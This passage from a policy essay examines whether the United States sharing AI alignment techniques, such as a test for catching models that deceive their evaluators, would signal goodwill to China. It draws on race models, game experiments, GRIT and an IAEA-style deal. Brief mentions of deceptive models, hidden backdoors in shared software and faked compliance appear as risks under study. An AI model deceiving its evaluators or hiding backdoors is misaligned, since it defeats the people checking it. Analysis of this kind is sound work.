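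China probably isn't that far behind, and the race may be getting more decisive if Amodei is right that AI is now speeding up its own development. Evidence of a modest American lead could therefore make Chinese developers more reckless, while evidence of an enormous one might discourage them. But a lead that large could also frighten Beijing into considering sabotage or a preventive war, possibilities that neither race model includes.

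In the public version of the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, each state knows both states' capabilities, so the leader can relax when it sees that the laggard is far behind. But an American offer would at first reveal only Washington's position, so Chinese developers might respond to a gap that American developers couldn't measure.

### An experiment with racing companies

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 people online to play companies in a two-player race. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a company forward one step and an unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also paid more in every round, whatever the other player did:

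| Player's choice | Payment if the rival chooses safe | Payment if the rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The company in front at the end also won a prize of 100, which was split in a tie. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and nobody knew which round would be the last. A winner could lose all its earnings in a setback, which was more likely the more often it had chosen unsafe development. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group that had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

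Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. They also found no significant link between players' choices and their general attitudes to risk, which a separate task measured. They then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions players made after the first round.

The clearest result was that players copied their rivals. If the rival had just chosen unsafe development, a player's odds of choosing it were about 1.8 times as high, so a 50% chance would become a 65% chance. This effect held up in the versions of the analysis that included it.

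The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those who were ahead more likely to choose it again.

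These results were exploratory and should be tested again with new players. The players risked only their own earnings, so the experiment can't show how people respond to a danger that threatens both sides. No player received a warning or a technique from the other. The players did respond to their rivals' actions, however, which gives some support to the idea that visible restraint by American companies would affect Chinese ones more than a warning would.

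### Conditions for caution and for racing

| What the rival learns or receives | It is more likely to be cautious if | It is more likely to race or take risks if |
|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous for everyone | It fears a disaster whoever causes it, and expects the sender to hold back too | The warning mainly convinces it that AI is powerful |
| The sender will slow down | It can check this quickly and has some trust in the sender | It has to rely on a promise, or sees a chance to overtake |
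| The size of the sender's lead | The lead is too large to close | The lead is small and a slight advantage could win the race |
| A technique that makes AI safer | The technique removes most of the danger, or better ones will follow soon | The technique makes a frightening system just safe enough to use |

Several conditions for racing seem to hold between the United States and China. The American lead is probably not large enough to make China give up, neither government has a good way to check the other's unreleased models, and Washington has said it won't slow down. An offer of alignment techniques on its own probably wouldn't make China more cautious, unless the Chinese government already worried about losing control and was looking for a reason to believe that Washington did too. The offer would matter in that case because it is fairly good evidence that the sender is afraid.

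But the offer probably wouldn't make China race much faster either. A rival can speed up only if it has been holding something back, and Chinese companies are already trying to close the gap. Beijing could still move money and chips towards its leading companies, so an offer could do some harm. The harm would be greatest with a rival that was behind but had chosen not to race, because the offer might lead it to start.

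For China, risk compensation is therefore the more serious concern. Even a company developing AI as fast as it can still decides whether to release a model, how much freedom to give its agents and how closely to watch them, and a modest improvement in monitoring could change those decisions. A sender could ask for restraint in exchange for the technique. Without such a bargain, it should at least find out whether the rival is holding back a system because of the danger the technique would reduce.

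## How the form of an offer changes what it conveys

A state can change what an offer conveys without changing the technique. If it trades a monitoring tool for a promise of restraint, its motive is obvious, whereas if it gives the tool away, it may be acting out of generosity, worry or a hidden aim. The trade is therefore weaker evidence of goodwill, but it also gives the rival less reason to suspect a trap.

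### Four ways to share one test

In one hypothetical case, American researchers have a good test for catching models that deceive their evaluators, and the US government wants China to have it.

Washington could let the researchers publish the test. Engineers in China and elsewhere could then read the method, write their own version and try to break it. Outside scrutiny can make people trust a security tool whoever designed it. Cryptographers around the world attacked the candidates for the Advanced Encryption Standard before the US government chose a Belgian design, which now protects most financial transactions. But publication would give up the United States' edge over every country, not just China, and the researchers might have published anyway, so Beijing would learn little about how Washington regards China. Declassifying a method that American agencies had kept secret would be more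 informative, because someone in government would have had to decide that China could have it.

Washington could also hand over the test in private. The president would get no public credit, which removes one motive that Chinese analysts might suspect, and Beijing could embarrass him by revealing the transfer. Kennedy ran a similar risk in 1962 when he secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey (Bunn, 2023, *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*). A president would accept that risk only if he badly wanted China to have the test. But a leak would hurt an exploitative president as much as a benign one, so a secret transfer is better evidence of worry than of good intentions. Secrecy would also leave Chinese engineers to look for a hidden weakness without help from experts in other countries.

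In an exchange between laboratories, the Chinese engineers could question the people who built the test and work out with them why it fails on a Chinese model. Ding found that complicated nuclear safety technology passed between rivals only when their scientists already knew each other. An exchange is also the form of offer most likely to raise suspicion that the sender is gathering intelligence. It may reveal little about the government's intentions, because American and Chinese scientists already cooperate routinely. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) report in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that researchers from these two countries work together more than those from any other pair. Beijing would learn something about Washington from one more joint project only if Washington had previously obstructed such work.

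| Form | Cost to the sender | Who sees it | What the rival can inspect | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Its edge over every country | Everyone | The whole method | None strongly, though a suspicious rival may think the sender wants to set standards |
| Private government transfer | Embarrassment at home if the transfer leaks | A few people on each side | Whatever the sender hands over, without outside help | Fear of an accident |
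| Exchange between scientists | Exposure of its own work, and a risk of espionage | The participants and probably both countries' spies | The method, and the people who made it | An attempt to learn about the rival, or goodwill if the government had to lift a ban |
| Conditional bargain | The technique, minus the value of what the rival gives up | Both governments and often the public | The technique, and usually whether the sender keeps its side | A manoeuvre to slow the rival, though an open one |

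A sender can combine these forms. If it mainly feared that Beijing would suspect a trap, it could publish the test and then offer engineers to help Chinese laboratories use it.

### What rivals can share safely

Bucknall and colleagues list four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance the most capable AI everywhere, help the rival more than its partner, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They compare these risks across four areas of research.

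They judged two areas to be easier. One is verification mechanisms, which are ways of checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Checking a claim the developer already knows to be true doesn't usually improve the model. The other is protocols, meaning written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. These mostly record what both sides already know, although a state can still push for standards that suit its own companies.

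Evaluations are harder to share because some include techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, helps evaluators find out what it can do, but also makes it better at many tasks. A test for a dangerous skill also gives anyone trying to build that skill a score to aim at. The fourth area, shared infrastructure, includes computers that a partner could use for almost anything.

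The risks also vary within each area. Bucknall and colleagues see little danger in sharing general software for running tests, such as Britain's Inspect, or in working together on how to evaluate monitoring systems. A verification project could be dangerous if inspectors learned about a data centre's security, or if one side secretly built in a way to fake compliance. To reduce that second risk, they suggest developing the mechanisms in public and paying people who find flaws. They assessed only the risks, so their ranking doesn't show which kind of cooperation would do the most good.

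The safest things to share tend to reveal the least about intent. In the earlier model, a sender made an offer whenever it would lose less than 5 by sharing. A benign sender would lose 4 and an exploitative one 7, so only the benign sender made the offer. If the package were an incident-reporting protocol, with losses of 0.5 and 1, both would offer it. The same could happen if the sender left out the most sensitive parts of the original package. If that reduced both losses in proportion, both types would make the offer once the losses fell below about 71% of their original size, because an exploitative sender would then lose less than 5. Washington's security reviewers would have good reasons to cut the package down, but each cut would make the offer less convincing.

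An offer can burden the sender without helping the rival, though. A state that let its rival check how much computing power its companies were using would do little to improve the rival's AI, but an exploitative state would probably have more to hide. Verification might therefore be fairly safe and informative if the sender opened its own data centres first. The Open Skies Treaty, which Bucknall and colleagues cite, let countries fly over each other's territory using only agreed sensors with a fixed resolution. An AI version would let inspectors measure total computing power without seeing what the computers were doing.

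A verification tool could also make later promises believable, even if sharing it conveys almost nothing at first. A promise to slow down means more to a rival that can check it.

### Starting with topics that reveal little

RAND recommends that Washington start with the safest topics. In January 2025 it suggested risk management, incident reporting, how to run a government safety institute, and the point at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need special treatment, among others. It was wary of technical work partly because safety research can have unexpected uses. Interpretability findings have in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs, which would help Chinese developers who can't buy enough advanced chips. RAND also worries about risk compensation, in which safety measures encourage people to take more risks. American officials saw this as a reason not to share nuclear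 locks with Pakistan.

RAND accepts that Chinese researchers might well discover the same techniques by themselves, but argues that a lead of a few months could matter a great deal if AI progress speeds up.

RAND still wants contact between experts to begin early, even without a specific project, because it thinks the lack of earlier contact hindered work on nuclear locks with China and Pakistan. Those are only two cases, and contact may be necessary but not enough, as Hecker found after the Cox report.

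Talks on risk management would prove little about American intentions, but they could make later offers easier to interpret. If an American deception test failed on a Chinese model, Chinese engineers who knew the test's developers from those talks could ask them about the failure before concluding that it was sabotage.

RAND also thinks the United States could learn from China, whose three AI regulations at the time all required some form of incident reporting. Washington would lose little by asking how well this had worked. Chinese officials who dislike hearing that their progress is the problem might be more receptive to an offer that included this question.

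### The sender's position and timing

An offer means more from the state that is ahead, which may soon be able to exploit its rival and so has the most need to reassure it. The leader also has more to lose by sharing. But its rival will check the offer for conditions that would keep it behind. If the offer comes from the state that is behind, the leader may think that state only wants time to catch up, much as Bessent assumed that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because it was behind. The trailing state could make a better impression by offering something it does well. If China is ahead in governing AI agents, as Li Yan believes, a Chinese offer to share its methods would be harder to dismiss.

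An offer made before any public accident can reveal a fear that the rival didn't know the sender had. After an accident, the rival already expects the sender to be afraid and can easily explain the offer as a response to the accident or an attempt to repair the sender's reputation, so its trust rises slightly less.

But an accident also makes a technique easier to judge. If Washington offered the monitoring that would have stopped the July attack on Hugging Face, Beijing could compare the tool with what went wrong. A defence against a danger seen only inside an American laboratory would be harder to judge. The sender should probably wait until the accident is over. Bunn notes that Kennedy could reach out to Moscow in 1963 because the Soviets had already withdrawn their missiles from Cuba, an advantage President Biden lacked while Russia was still fighting in Ukraine.

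The sender's other actions may matter more than the timing of the offer. Trade restrictions can more than cancel the trust that an offer earns, as in the example based on Gorbachev's complaint about milking machines. Matching restraint by the sender would increase trust instead. Suppose that Washington also made American companies pass the test before releasing their strongest models, and that Beijing thought a benign government would do this 60% of the time and an exploitative one 20%. If the offer alone had raised Beijing's trust from 0.3 to 0.46, the restraint would raise it to 0.72.

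### Osgood's arms race in reverse

The psychologist Charles Osgood thought that a state could win over a hostile rival through a series of one-sided steps. He believed that the arms race continued because each side copied the other's threats and took them as proof that its enemy was as bad as it had thought. If so, the two sides might copy peaceful acts too. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), a Harvard student newspaper's report of a talk he gave to a disarmament group, says he described a good initiative as a peaceful act that offers "a template for equivalent activities". One of his examples was making the American early-warning system work in both directions, to show that the United States didn't mean to strike first. This would have been a good signal under the separating condition, since a country planning a surprise attack would lose much more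 by it than a peaceful one.

In a book the next year, Osgood called his programme Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, reprinted his rules. A state should announce each step in public before taking it, present it as part of a policy of reducing tension, and invite the other side to respond. It should vary the steps, including scientific and economic ones as well as military ones, and take bigger risks only as the other side responds. It should continue for a considerable time even if the other side does not respond. Bunn adds that Osgood opposed demanding any particular response, because a tense rival would probably think the demand excessive. If the rival did something hostile, the state should answer firmly while remaining open to reducing tension.

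The announcement helps because the rival might otherwise misunderstand the step. If an American company delayed a model, it might be waiting for chips, and Beijing would have to know the delay was restraint before it could copy it.

Persistence after a rebuff is probably the most informative part of an offer, because a state that took the first step to get something would be likely to stop when it got nothing. Suppose a benign sender would take a second step after a rebuff 50% of the time and an exploitative one only 10%. The second step would then multiply the receiver's odds that the sender is benign by five. If the first step had doubled those odds, a receiver that started at a probability of 0.3 would reach 0.81, compared with 0.63 if each step had only doubled them.

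Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, tested a version of GRIT by having 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. The opponent followed one of four programmed strategies. Under GRIT, it said it wanted to cooperate, announced its moves and retaliated somewhat if exploited. This produced more cooperation than making deceitful announcements, silently copying the participants' last move, or cooperating half the time. The advantage disappeared near the end, after all four programmes had been cooperating steadily without announcements. Announcements may therefore speed up cooperation without raising the level it eventually reaches. Groups responded to GRIT as well as individuals did, which is encouraging because governments decide in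 groups.

The best-known historical case is what the sociologist Amitai Etzioni called the Kennedy experiment. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere while it negotiated a treaty with the Soviet Union. The Soviets stopped jamming Voice of America so that people could hear the speech, and printed all of it in Pravda. Khrushchev announced a halt to the production of strategic bombers five days later, and within about six weeks the two countries had agreed on a hotline and a treaty banning most tests. Over the following months, both sides announced cuts in military spending and in the production of nuclear material for weapons.

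It is hard to know how much of this to credit to GRIT. The two governments consulted informally before the announcements, so the steps were less one-sided than they looked. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said that he didn't hear of GRIT until decades later, although the arms control researcher Sarah Bidgood notes that Kennedy's papers list a copy of Osgood's book sent by someone in Ann Arbor. The missile crisis had also frightened both governments. Their steps carried little risk, too. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today*, the United States could have reversed its steps without major harm to its security. This made it easy for Kennedy to start, but it would have been just as easy for a president who meant to deceive Khrushchev.

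By autumn the experiment was stalling. Etzioni blamed objections from allies, especially West Germany, and the approach of an election year. Washington had also expected the Soviets only to reciprocate, but they began to propose initiatives of their own, and Washington had to respond or lose goodwill. An American offer of alignment techniques could create the same difficulty if it succeeded. If Beijing replied by opening one of its laboratories to American evaluators and inviting Washington to do the same, a president who had planned to share only a monitoring tool would have to go further or look insincere.

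President George H. W. Bush tried something similar in 1991, withdrawing most short-range nuclear weapons from overseas and taking bombers off alert. Moscow answered with similar cuts, and Bunn says these were the fastest nuclear reductions ever. But the Soviet Union was collapsing, which probably gave both governments their own reasons to bring scattered weapons under control.

GRIT can't work if one side doesn't want restraint. Evangelista's *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* examines talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreeing on the main terms of a disarmament treaty by May 1955. Declassified documents suggest that the talks failed because the United States did not favour an agreement at the time. Chinese analysts who hear Trump say that "whoever wins AI wins" may wonder whether Washington would want mutual restraint even if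 Beijing offered it.

Alignment techniques also fit GRIT imperfectly because a state can't take back a method it has shared and can only stop sharing more. Each step is therefore more informative than a pause in testing, and riskier. According to Bidgood, Osgood later put more emphasis on protecting the state that goes first. Bidgood also cites Nicholas Wheeler's warning that GRIT gives no assurance that rivals who behave well on small matters will do so when the stakes are higher. A sender might begin with incident reports, continue with evaluations and end with better training methods. If Beijing behaved well with the reports, that would be weak evidence of what it would do with the training methods.

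### Trading knowledge for restraint

A state can make its offer conditional on a response from its rival. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which a leader shares knowledge and a laggard stops competing. The deal is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building bombs.

In the model, two states accumulate knowledge about AI. In each period, a state can spend resources on research, which may produce a discovery and may cause an accident that hurts both. Any discovery could turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race, benefits the winner and harms the loser from then on. Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal,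 both start racing.

The leader can then be sure of winning, while the laggard gets a growing supply of tested knowledge without doing the work itself. Both face fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

Whether the leader and the laggard agree to a deal depends on the gap between them. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard that is one discovery behind refuses because it has a good chance of overtaking. If it is three or more behind, the leader refuses because it expects to win anyway. Both accept only when the gap is two. In this example, the penalty for losing the race is 4 per period. If it were only 1, the laggard would accept at any gap, but the leader would always refuse because it would have less to fear from a race. A larger penalty for losing can therefore make a deal easier, but only at certain gaps. If China is close enough to believe that it can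 catch up, as McGuire says, it may refuse for the same reason as the laggard that is one discovery behind.

Each state keeps the deal because it would lose more than it gained by breaking it, so neither needs to believe that the other is benign. In the basic model, each knows exactly what the other wants, and there is nothing to signal. Suppose that China gained 1 a year from the knowledge it received and could gain 5 at once by breaking the deal. If it valued each year's gain at 90% of the previous year's, the future years of the deal would be worth 9, and it would keep the deal. If it expected the race to end after five more years, they would be worth only about 3.7, and it would break it.

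Stafford and Trager likewise find that the deal works best when transformative AI is probably a long way off. If Amodei is right that AI has begun to speed up its own development, there may be little time left to make it.

A gift requires more trust than a continuing trade. The receiver of a gift has to ask why the sender is being generous, and the sender has no hold over what the receiver does next. In a continuing trade, the receiver can see what the sender gets out of it, and each side can stop if the other cheats. *The IAEA Solution* concludes that neither party needs perfect monitoring. It considers one version in which the laggard can do research in secret and another in which the leader can hide its discoveries, and finds that deals remain possible in some cases, for instance if the leader hands over one discovery on a fixed schedule.

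The real IAEA offers some support. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them, and the treaty promised an exchange of peaceful nuclear technology. Several of those states could have built a bomb within years, which gave Washington and Moscow a reason to meet their demands. But some studies find that countries receiving civilian help became more likely to seek weapons, and at least one historian doubts that the treaty was a trade. Agreement was also easier because Washington and Moscow already had the bomb, so the other states weren't waiting to see who would get it first.

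China would be giving up the chance to develop transformative AI first. In Stafford and Trager's model, nobody can act after the race ends, and the loser knows in advance how much it will suffer. But Beijing would have to guess what the United States would do with transformative AI, so it would still need to trust Washington about the thing it fears most. Wu Xinbo already suspects that talks on AI are meant to delay China, and this deal would be designed to do that.

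A deal might also collapse if the leader shares only alignment techniques. Stafford and Trager found that paying the laggard money to stop racing sometimes fails when sharing technology would have worked. The laggard falls further behind each year, until the leader no longer fears it and can stop paying. The laggard expects this, so it keeps racing. Sharing technology avoids this by keeping the laggard close enough to threaten to race again. Monitoring tools wouldn't do that, so a deal that gave China only monitoring tools might collapse like a cash deal. The techniques that could sustain a deal are the ones that also make AI more capable, which the United States has the most reason to keep to itself.
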